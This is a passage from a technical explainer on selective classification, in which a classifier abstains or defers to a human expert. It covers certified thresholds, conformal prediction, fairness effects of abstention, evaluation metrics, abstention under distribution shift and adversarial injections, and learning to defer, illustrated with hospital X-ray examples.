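4. If *b* is below *r*\*, lower the threshold. Otherwise raise it. Then return to step 2, halving the remaining range each time.

The sum in step 3 is the tail of a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer among *n* inputs if the true error rate is *b*. The bound is the error rate at which a result this good would rarely occur by chance. The search takes ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ steps, and each step has at most a δ/⌈log₂ *m*⌉ chance of producing a bound that is too low. The chance that any bound is too low is therefore at most δ, so the user can trust whichever threshold the search ends on.

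Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled films and wants a selective risk of at most 5%, with δ = 0.05. The search takes ten steps, so each may fail with probability 0.005. It might begin like this:

| Films accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.2% | Accept more |
| 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 6.2% | Accept fewer |
| 625 | 17 | 2.7% | 4.9% | Accept more |

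At 750 films, the observed rate is below the target, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%.

The method uses only the order in which the score ranks the inputs, so the guarantee holds even if the score is not a probability. A poor score reduces coverage, and if it is bad enough, there may be no threshold that meets the target. In that case, the method still returns the bound it reached.

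The best-known result of the 2017 paper is on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, and counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses (top-5). They reported a guarantee, with probability 99.9%, that the error rate would be at most 2%. On about 25,000 photographs kept for testing, the network answered 59.4% of the time and was wrong on 1.9% of its answers. When only the first guess counted, it answered 26% of the time under the same 2% target.

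The published figures don't quite support a probability of 99.9%. In the sample used to set the threshold, the network accepted about 14,800 photographs and got about 270 wrong, or 1.8%. If the true error rate were 2%, a result that good would occur about 5% of the time, far more than the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows. With δ = 0.001, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%. The method is sound, but certifying a 2% error rate at the stated confidence would have required accepting somewhat fewer photographs.

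Geifman and El-Yaniv also compared the softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two did equally well on smaller photo collections. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, counting only the first guess, the error rate was 10% with the softmax response and more than 20% with dropout.

### Training a network to abstain

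Adding a threshold after training doesn't change the classifier, which learned to label every input, including those it will abstain on. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares this to an exam in which students answer five out of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet is a network with three outputs that share early layers. One predicts the label. Another, the selection function, gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if it is above 0.5. Training minimises the selective risk plus a penalty of λ · max(0, *c* − coverage)², where *c* is now the target coverage. Without the penalty, the network could lower its risk by answering almost nothing.

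The remaining output predicts the label for every training input, and users discard it after training. Without it, the network might settle on a subset of the inputs early in training, before it has learned any useful features. The final loss weights this output's errors and the selective loss equally.

Coverage on new data can miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the time. To correct this, the user runs the network on fresh, unlabeled inputs and sets the threshold so that 30% of the selection scores fall below it. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 5,000 such inputs the true coverage is within two percentage points of the target with probability 0.95.

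After this correction, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than a threshold on the softmax response at every coverage tested below 100%:

| Coverage on CIFAR-10 | SelectiveNet error rate | Softmax response error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

At 80% coverage, the improvement is about 15 fewer errors in 8,000 answers, but the user has to train a separate network for each target coverage. The correction fixes the coverage but does not guarantee the risk, so a user who needs an error guarantee still has to apply the 2017 method to the selection scores.

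### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from held-out data, but it gives a set of plausible labels for each input and guarantees how often that set contains the true label. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

In a simple version, the program starts with 999 labelled films that it did not train on. For each film, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability it gave the true label. It sorts the scores and uses the 950th smallest, say 0.8, as a cut-off. For a new film, it lists every label that scores at most 0.8, which means every label it gives a probability of at least 20%.

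If the new film comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the list contains its true label with probability at least 95%. This is because the true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95% chance of falling in the lowest 950 places, and whenever it does, the true label is on the list. In general, for *n* labelled films and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. The argument holds even if the program's probabilities are badly wrong, though the lists may then be too long to be useful.

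This becomes a rule for abstaining if the program answers only when the list has exactly one label. With two possible labels and a cut-off of 0.8, it answers when it considers one of them more than 80% likely, so the rule is again a threshold on confidence.

However, the 95% guarantee applies to all films, including those on which the program abstains, so the error rate among answered films can exceed 5%. Suppose the program processes 1,000 films and lists both labels for 400 of them. Those 400 lists cannot miss the true label, so if the lists miss it as often as the guarantee allows, all 50 misses fall on the 600 answered films, an error rate of 8.3%. The bound on selective risk is α divided by the coverage (the share of films answered), so it gets weaker the more the program abstains. Writers on conformal prediction often use "coverage" to mean the 95% instead. A hospital that wants to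 limit errors among the answered films should use a method that bounds that rate directly, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

### What the guarantees leave out

Both guarantees are averages over inputs from the same distribution as the labelled sample. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample, the threshold search gives the hospital a threshold whose selective risk is below the target. The conformal 95% is an average over the labelled sample as well as the new film, so a hospital with an unlucky sample may get less than 95%.

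Neither guarantee applies to a particular film or group of patients. At a selective risk of 2%, the program's readings of some accepted films may be almost certainly right and others almost certainly wrong. The program can also meet a 2% target while misreading every infant's film, if infants are rare and it makes few errors on adults.

The hospital could certify a threshold on infants' films alone. But even if it fixed a single threshold in advance, it would need 149 accepted infant films with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk for infants is below 2%. It would also have to know in advance which groups to check.

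Abstaining can even make a group worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained standard classifiers on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the label. One dataset used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

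The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and irrelevant feature, and then raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst-off group behaved differently:

- On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, it fell as the classifier abstained more.
- On three datasets, including the chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
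- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the difference between the two grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence score when a prediction is right and minus the score when it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero, both right and wrong. The effect on accuracy depends on how many right and wrong predictions remain. For a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, accuracy rises with the threshold if it started above 50% and falls if it started below.

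Suppose, for instance, that the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for the first group and −0.5 for the second. Without abstention, the classifier is right on 84% of the first group and 31% of the second. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, its accuracy on the cases it still answers is 96% in the first group and 18% in the second. If the second group is small, average accuracy rises, which hides that group's decline.

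One group's lower initial accuracy does not fully explain why the gap widens. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that makes the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions at each threshold but spreads them randomly across the groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst-off group. Replacing the softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

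A training method called group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, did help. It made the groups' accuracies more similar before any abstention, and raising the threshold then improved the worst-off group's accuracy on all five datasets. However, the method requires a group label for each training example, and many datasets do not include these labels.

### Choosing a score for the whole curve

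Researchers usually compare confidence scores without fixing a threshold by calculating the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence. An error at the top of the confidence ranking is included at every coverage, and it raises the selective risk most at low coverage, where the classifier gives few other answers.

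They propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, is the average share of inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. For ten predictions with one error, the two measures are:

| Confidence rank of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
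| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10 (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from first place to second reduces the AURC by a third but the AUGRC by only a tenth.

The AUGRC also has a simple formula. Let *a* be the accuracy without abstention and *q* the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. Then AUGRC = (1 − *q*)·*a*·(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/2. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, random scores give an AUGRC of 0.05 and a perfect ranking gives 0.005. Improving either accuracy or ranking always lowers the AUGRC, but not always the AURC.

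The choice of measure changes which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of the six when they switched measures. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than a rival that was better at both classifying and ranking. The rival scored worse because of a few confident errors among its 446, on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A measure this sensitive to a few examples may reflect labelling mistakes.

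Some recent work still relies on the older measure, AURC. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), for instance, uses it to score abstention based on the softmax response. A hospital that has already chosen a threshold needs the selective risk and coverage at that threshold, and neither area matters much for that purpose.

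### How far classifiers are from the best possible curve

A perfect confidence score would rank every correct prediction above every error. A classifier with 90% accuracy would then make no errors at any coverage up to 90%. At 95% coverage, it would have to accept some errors, and its accuracy would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall below this curve and trace the gap to five sources:

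- The input may not determine the label, as with a film so blurred that nobody could read it.
- The network may be too simple to learn the right rule.
- The score may rank errors above correct predictions.
- The sample used to set the threshold or measure the accuracy may be too small.
- Training may have stopped short of the best solution, or the inputs may have changed since.

No confidence score can remove label noise, so part of the gap may be impossible to close. The sources of the gap also interact. For example, a larger network often both learns a better rule and ranks its predictions better.

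Calibrating the scores is a popular remedy that does little to improve their ranking. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Calibration matters for Chow's rule, which compares the score with a threshold based on the penalty for abstaining. But a correction that replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.90 with 0.70 leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so at any given coverage the program accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors as before.

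The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by one number before the softmax. This can occasionally change how inputs rank by confidence, but only when there are three or more classes. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have scores of 0.576 and 0.512, and dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes the scores to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Such reversals require a particular pattern among the less likely classes, so the overall gain is small.

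Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because the networks' disagreements contain information that a single network's score lacks, but it requires training and running all five.

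They also describe a way to check whether a score can still improve. A second, small network predicts the classifier's errors from the features the classifier has computed. If its predictions are better than the classifier's own score, that score misses useful information in the features. The second network gained little on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it gained a lot over the ordinary softmax response but almost nothing over the five-network average.

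A smaller experiment tested two versions of the language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The area of the gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version, which was also more accurate (74.5% against 59.6%). For the smaller model, the area was only 0.018 on the quarter of questions with the least noise and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. These comparisons need some caution because the area of the gap is calculated from the AURC, which Traub and colleagues note still depends on overall accuracy. Part of the larger model's advantage may therefore come from its higher accuracy rather than from knowing better when to abstain.

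The gap also widens when the inputs change. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photographs more heavily with noise, blur and simulated weather, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the best possible curve. The networks made more of their errors with high confidence, and a threshold cannot filter those errors out.

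## Abstaining on inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a hospital runs the threshold search from the last section on 6,000 labelled adult films. At the final threshold, the program accepts 5,000 films and misreads 70 of them, or 1.4%. Allowing for an unlucky sample, the search gives an upper bound of 1.9%, so the hospital can claim an error rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The hospital then opens a children's ward. Of the next 1,000 films that the program accepts, 800 show adults and 200 show infants. Infants' hearts are wide relative to their chests, so the program scores many healthy hearts as clear cases of enlargement. It misreads about 11 of the adults' films and 140 of the infants', so the error rate is now 15% overall and 70% among the infants.

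The binomial formula still gives a correct bound for films like the 6,000 labelled ones, and the error rate on adults is still below 2%. The proof fails only at its last step, which assumes that the error rate in use equals the error rate on those films. An error rate is an average over kinds of film, weighted by how common each kind is, and the weights have changed. Conformal prediction fails at the corresponding step. Its proof requires the new film's score to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this condition fails when the distribution changes.

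The hospital can sometimes correct for the change by reweighting. If infants make up 1% of the labelled films and 20% of the new ones, each labelled infant film should count 20 times. But reweighting doesn't help if the labelled sample contains no infants.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed that a guarantee is still possible if the program can abstain and can see the new inputs, without labels, before it decides which to accept. Their framework is called PQ learning, after its two distributions. The training inputs come from a distribution P, and the test inputs come from any other distribution Q. One unknown rule from the hypothesis class labels both. The program produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which it will use that classifier, and it has to keep two numbers small:

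- the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and misreads
- the share of inputs from P that it rejects

The second number concerns P because nobody can limit the rejections on Q in advance. If every new film shows an infant, rejecting all of them may be correct. The rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of inputs that must be replaced to turn P into Q. If infants replace 20% of the patients and the program rejects 1% of ordinary films, it rejects at most 21% of the new films.

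The framework allows different cut-offs for infants and adults, provided that the program knows the patient's age and its class of possible rules includes ones with two cut-offs. It does not cover changes in the rule itself. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software that detects illegal images, where a new law could change whether the same image is illegal.

### Why the program has to see the test inputs

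If the positive points on a line are those inside one unknown interval, and every training point is negative, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. A program that must avoid all errors then has to reject every point in those gaps, so it rejects almost every future input, including ordinary ones.

If the program has access to the test points, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, five of them, and predict "negative" everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the program makes at most five errors.

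A program that chooses its accepted region without looking at the test inputs is also open to a simple attack. An adversary finds one input that the program accepts and misclassifies, then submits it thousands of times. This can push the error rate near 100% for any classifier with a single accepted error, however good its confidence score is. A similar problem can arise without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which might each have looked normal to a program trained on older scans but together would have formed a suspicious cluster.

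The method needs a batch of test inputs, which limits where it can be used. A hospital that must read each film immediately could still run the method every night and review the films that it rejects.

### Rejectron

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, takes *n* labelled training inputs, *n* unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance ε:

1. Find a classifier *h* in the class that fits all the training labels.
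2. Among the rules that agree with *h* on every training input, find the rule *c* that disagrees with *h* on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If *c* and *h* disagree on no more than a share ε of the test set, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which *c* and *h* disagree, and return to step 2.

Suppose each rule in the class has one cut-off for adults and another for infants. All 10,000 training films show adults, but 2,000 of the 10,000 test films show infants. The tolerance is 2%. The training data don't determine the infants' cut-off, so *h* might use the adult cut-off for infants too, classifying 1,500 of them as enlarged and 500 as normal.

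In the first round, the algorithm finds a rule that agrees with *h* on the training films but classifies every infant as normal. The two disagree on 15% of the test set, so the algorithm rejects those films. In the second round, it finds a rule that classifies every infant as enlarged, and it rejects the other 500 infants. A rule could now disagree with *h* only on a few adults whose heart widths fall between the widest normal heart and the narrowest enlarged heart in the training set. These adults make up less than 2% of the test set, so the algorithm stops, having rejected all the infants and nearly none of the adults.

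The limit on errors follows from the stopping condition. The true rule fits the training labels, so the algorithm considers it in step 2. If the accepted inputs that *h* misclassified made up more than a fraction ε of the test set, the true rule would disagree with *h* on all of them, and the algorithm would not stop.

The limit on rejections has two parts. Every *c* agrees with *h* on the training inputs, so the algorithm never rejects a training input. Each round also rejects more than a share ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. A rejected region that depends on so few rules and contains none of the *n* training inputs is unlikely to contain many other ordinary inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of *n* fresh ordinary inputs that Rejectron rejects is at most

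((2*d*/ε) log₂(2*n*) + log₂(1/δ)) / *n*,

where *d* is the VC dimension, which is 2 for the rules with two cut-offs. With a tolerance of 2% and δ = 0.05, the limit on rejections is 29% for 10,000 films and 0.4% for a million. These limits hold even if the adversary has seen *h* and the fresh inputs before it chooses the test set.

Rejectron resembles the Consistent Selective Strategy, which abstains whenever any two rules that fit the training data disagree, but Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect only a few test inputs. In the example with points on two arcs, the older strategy abstains with probability 1, while Rejectron's limit on rejections still applies because straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of only 3. In exchange, the user has to accept some errors.

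Learning also requires more labelled examples when test inputs are unrestricted. To bring the sum of the two rates below ε, a program needs on the order of *d*/ε² examples, compared with *d*/ε when the distribution stays fixed. For ε = 0.01, that is a factor of 100. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do better, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

Noise is a greater problem. Suppose the best rule in the class misclassifies 2% of the training inputs and 2% of the test inputs. In the worst case, no method can guarantee that the error rate on test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs both stay below 5%. If the best rule's error rate is η on both the training and test inputs, the limit is √(η/8).

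### Strange inputs in an ordinary stream

Inputs often arrive one at a time, and the program must respond to each before seeing the next. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of ordinary inputs from a fixed distribution, into which an adversary can insert any number of its own. The program predicts or abstains on each input, then sees the correct label but not whether the adversary inserted the input. The correct labels all follow one rule from the class. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the program only if the input was ordinary.

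In KWIK learning, where every abstention counts, an adversary can force a program learning a cut-off on the real line to abstain without limit. Here, abstentions on inserted inputs don't count, so the program can abstain wherever ordinary inputs are rare. To do this, it needs to know the distribution of ordinary inputs, but not their labels. The X-ray program, for example, would need to know how heart widths are distributed among the hospital's usual patients.

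*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best algorithm so far for this case. For cut-offs, the algorithm tracks the gap, the range of widths on which the remaining cut-offs disagree. It measures its remaining uncertainty as 1 + βρ, where ρ is the share of ordinary films that fall in the gap and the user chooses β. When a film arrives, the algorithm calculates what this number would become under each possible label. If both results are more than three quarters of the current value, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake always reduces the uncertainty by at least a quarter.

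With β = 1,000 and a gap that contains 10% of ordinary films, the uncertainty is 101. If a new film divides the gap into parts containing 8% and 2% of ordinary films, one label would leave an uncertainty of 81 and the other 21. Because 21 is below three quarters of 101, the program predicts the label that leaves 81. If that prediction is wrong, the gap shrinks to 2%.

For cut-offs, the program always predicts while the gap contains more than one ordinary film in 1,000, and always abstains in the gap once it contains fewer than one in 3,000. It therefore guesses at first and learns from its mistakes. Once the gap is small, ordinary films fall in it so rarely that the adversary probably inserted any film found there. The adversary can keep inserting films that halve the range of possible cut-offs, but the program soon abstains on all of them.

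For a general class, the uncertainty is the sum of β^*k* ρ_*k* for *k* from 0 to *d*, where ρ_*k* is the probability that the remaining hypotheses can label *k* ordinary inputs in every possible way. Over *T* inputs, the algorithm makes at most *d* ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and an expected 2*T*/β abstentions on ordinary inputs. For cut-offs, with *T* and β both equal to a million, it makes at most 48 mistakes and an expected two abstentions on ordinary inputs.

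Without knowledge of the ordinary distribution, the program does much worse. Goel and colleagues found algorithms for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) later corrected parts of their argument for this case. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, and Blanchard and colleagues then improved it. The table adds mistakes to expected abstentions on ordinary inputs and leaves out constants:

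| Ordinary distribution | Source | Classes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Goel and colleagues | Finite VC dimension | *d*² log *T* |
| Known | Blanchard and colleagues | Finite VC dimension | *d* log *T* |
| Unknown | Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1 | √(*T* log *T*) |
| Unknown | Yu and Blanchard | Finite VC dimension | *d*² *T*^(3/4), times a power of log *T* |
| Unknown | Blanchard and colleagues | Finite VC dimension | √(*dT*) |

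For a million inputs (*T* = 1,000,000) and *d* = 1, √(*dT*) is 1,000. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no algorithm can do better than order √*T*.

The adversary divides the stream into about √*T* blocks and gives each block its own set of about √*T* possible inputs, only one of which is positive. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserted the rest. When an unfamiliar input appears, predicting "negative" is wrong with probability about 1/√*T*. Abstaining counts as an error only if the block is the ordinary one, which also has probability about 1/√*T*. Whatever the program does, each such input adds about 1/√*T* errors on average, so the total over *T* inputs is on the order of √*T*.

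A program can make fewer mistakes if it abstains more. Blanchard and colleagues show that, over *T* inputs, it can limit mistakes to order *T*^α and abstentions on ordinary inputs to order *dT*^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. They also show that no algorithm can improve on this for every class. With a million inputs and *d* = 1, limiting mistakes to about 100 means about 10,000 such abstentions.

These last results apply to an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance. If it can react to the ordinary inputs and the program's answers, guarantees that don't require knowing the distribution exist only for classes with extra structure, and they can be very weak. For linear classifiers with *p* features and *T* inputs, the bound on mistakes includes a term of order *p*⁵ log⁵ *T*. With two features and a million inputs, this term is about 16 million, more than the number of inputs.

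None of the bounds penalize the system for abstaining on inserted inputs, but someone has to handle those inputs. If an adversary inserts 10,000 strange films, a radiologist may have to read all of them.

### The cost of computing, and testing for harmful shift

Rejectron has to find the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on a given set of examples. This is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so researchers know of no efficient method that always works. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids this problem by letting the program accept or reject the test set as a whole. If the program accepts, its error rate on the test set must be below ε. If the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, it must accept. Either condition may fail with a small probability.

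Such a program looks only for differences between the two distributions that could make its predictions wrong, because testing whether the distributions are identical can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. One test estimates the true rule very precisely from the training data, then counts how many test inputs fall where the rules still consistent with that estimate disagree. If few do, the predictions are safe however much the inputs have changed in other regions.

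Another test compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the mean of each feature and the correlation between two features. If all moments up to some degree match, the program fits a polynomial of that degree to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. The method works when the rule being learned lies between two polynomials of that degree whose average squared difference on the training inputs is small.

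The running times are polynomial in the number of features, but some have very large exponents. For linear classifiers with noisy labels and Gaussian (bell-curve) training inputs, the exponent is of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 100 for ε = 0.1. Without noise, combining the two tests lowers the exponent to order log(1/ε). For some other classes, certifying the predictions is much harder than learning. Learning monotone functions of *d* binary features from a fixed distribution takes roughly 2^√*d* steps, but adding a test for shift raises this to at least the order of 2^*d*. For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is an increase from about a thousand steps to at least about 10³⁰.

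*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting a whole test set and choosing which inputs to reject are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, if the training distribution can be anything, although the first seems much easier. The proof converts a program that rejects whole test sets into one that abstains on individual inputs. When the original program rejects a test set, it has distinguished the test inputs from the training inputs. The method uses this distinction to divide the inputs into regions, then applies the program again within each region until the program accepts the region or the region contains almost only training inputs or almost only test inputs. The new program abstains in the regions that contain almost no training inputs.

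The equivalence means that known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to testing. An efficient method for linear classifiers that worked for every training distribution would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The same paper avoids this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the program query the labels of training-type inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

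The other way to avoid this problem is to assume a well-behaved training distribution. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) do this for PQ learning in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a polynomial that takes much larger values on the test inputs than on training inputs with the same predicted label, and rejects the inputs with the most extreme values. For rules of the form "positive if any of these *s* combinations of conditions holds", the algorithm lowers the exponent of the running time from about √*s* to about log² *s*. But this result requires the training inputs to be uniformly random strings of bits, so it doesn't apply to medical images.

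If labels are noisy, the guarantee is weaker even for a test set that passes. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of inputs and nothing has shifted, the usual guarantee allows an error rate of 15%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) lowers this to 10% with a different training objective. Both guarantees include a term for how well a single rule can fit both the training and test labels, and no program can estimate this term without test labels. If the correct labels change while the inputs look the same, all of these tests will pass.

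### Confidence scores and novelty detectors in experiments

Programs often use a novelty detector to decide when to abstain. The detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), many of the scores used in selective classification come from such detectors. However, novelty detection and selective classification have different aims, because an unfamiliar input can be easy to classify. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a language model that flags every unfamiliar legal question, which may avoid false confidence but still be of little use.

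It isn't clear that a measure of novelty ranks errors better than ordinary confidence does. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares confidence with distance from the training data, measured in a network's internal features. It notes that simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat in large comparisons when the classifier is well trained, and it cites evidence that the best score depends on the classifier.

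Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, the network that learns when to abstain, on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters, then tested it on two sets. One mixed equal numbers of new lower-case letters and capitals. For the other, an adversary found, for each letter, one image that a classifier misread, made 3,000 copies with a tiny change to a single pixel, and mixed these with ordinary letters.

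| Test inputs | Rejected | Error rate on accepted inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Mixture with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Mixture with repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well, rejecting about 71% of them if it rejected lower-case letters in the mixture at its usual rate. It had almost no defence against the repeated errors. The 76.78% error rate probably refers to the adversary's images alone, because the rate for an equal mixture with ordinary letters could not be much above 56%.

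The researchers also trained a second classifier to distinguish the unlabelled test images from the training images, and rejected those it identified as test images. At a suitable threshold, this simplified relative of Rejectron had low error rates on both mixtures and rejected few ordinary letters. Without test labels, a user could measure how many images each threshold rejected but not the error rate, and so might not know which threshold to choose.

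Rabanser and Papernot tested a more realistic shift using Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. They also trained classifiers on a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped classes, then rotated, sheared or moved the test points. As with their corrupted photographs, abstaining became less effective as the shift grew. They recommend combining abstention with either a score that ranks errors well under shift or a separate shift detector.

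## Learning to defer to a human expert

Confidence and novelty scores describe only the program, but whether to defer depends on who is more likely to be right, the program or the expert.

Suppose a program reads 80% of films with an unusual chest shape correctly, and a radiologist reads 90% of them correctly. On films where the only sign of disease is a faint change in texture, the program is right 60% of the time and the radiologist 50%. A program that abstains below 70% confidence keeps the oddly shaped chests and passes on the faint textures, which is the wrong way round. For 100 films of each kind:

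| Who reads the films | Chest shape | Faint texture | Correct out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program reads all | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Radiologist reads all | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Program abstains below 70% confidence | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| The more accurate reader takes each kind | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The threshold does worse here than either reader alone. Learning to defer is the study of how a program can learn the better division of work from examples.

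### The system loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe such a system with two functions. The classifier *h* gives a label, and the deferral rule *r* returns 1 to defer and 0 to answer. If *y* is the true label and *m* is the expert's answer, the system loss is

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ].

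Each expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the share of all cases that end in a wrong answer, whether the model or the expert gave it.

For a film *x*, let *p* be the probability of its most likely label and *q* the probability that the radiologist reads it correctly. If the program answers, its best choice is the most likely label, which is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it defers, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The choice for one film doesn't affect the others, so the system loss is lowest when the program defers exactly on the films where *q* ≥ *p*.

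Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the program and the radiologist are correct on a given case. If we treat the radiologist's time for one reading as equivalent to *c* errors, the program should defer when *q* − *c* ≥ *p*. For an expert who is never wrong, *q* is 1 and the condition becomes *p* ≤ 1 − *c*, which is Chow's rule.

The radiologist may also have information that the program lacks, such as the patient's history. The program can still defer well without it if it learns which films the radiologist tends to read correctly.

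### Treating "defer" as an extra class

Training usually changes a network's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. The system loss counts errors, and a slight change in the weights usually alters no decision, so the count stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions as minimizing the system loss.

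Mozannar and Sontag give the network one output for each label and one more for "defer". If *s*(*y*) and *s*(defer) are the shares that the softmax gives to the correct label and to "defer", the loss on one training example is

−log *s*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *s*(defer).

The term −log *s*(*y*) is the ordinary training loss, which rewards the network for giving the correct label a large share. The other term rewards it for giving "defer" a large share, but only on examples the expert got right. After training, the network defers when "defer" has the largest share.

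Averaged over many films that look the same, the loss weights each label by its probability and "defer" by *q*. It is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights. For the oddly shaped chests, the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, so the shares are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, and the network defers. For the faint textures, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so the shares are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the network answers. Both decisions agree with the best rule.

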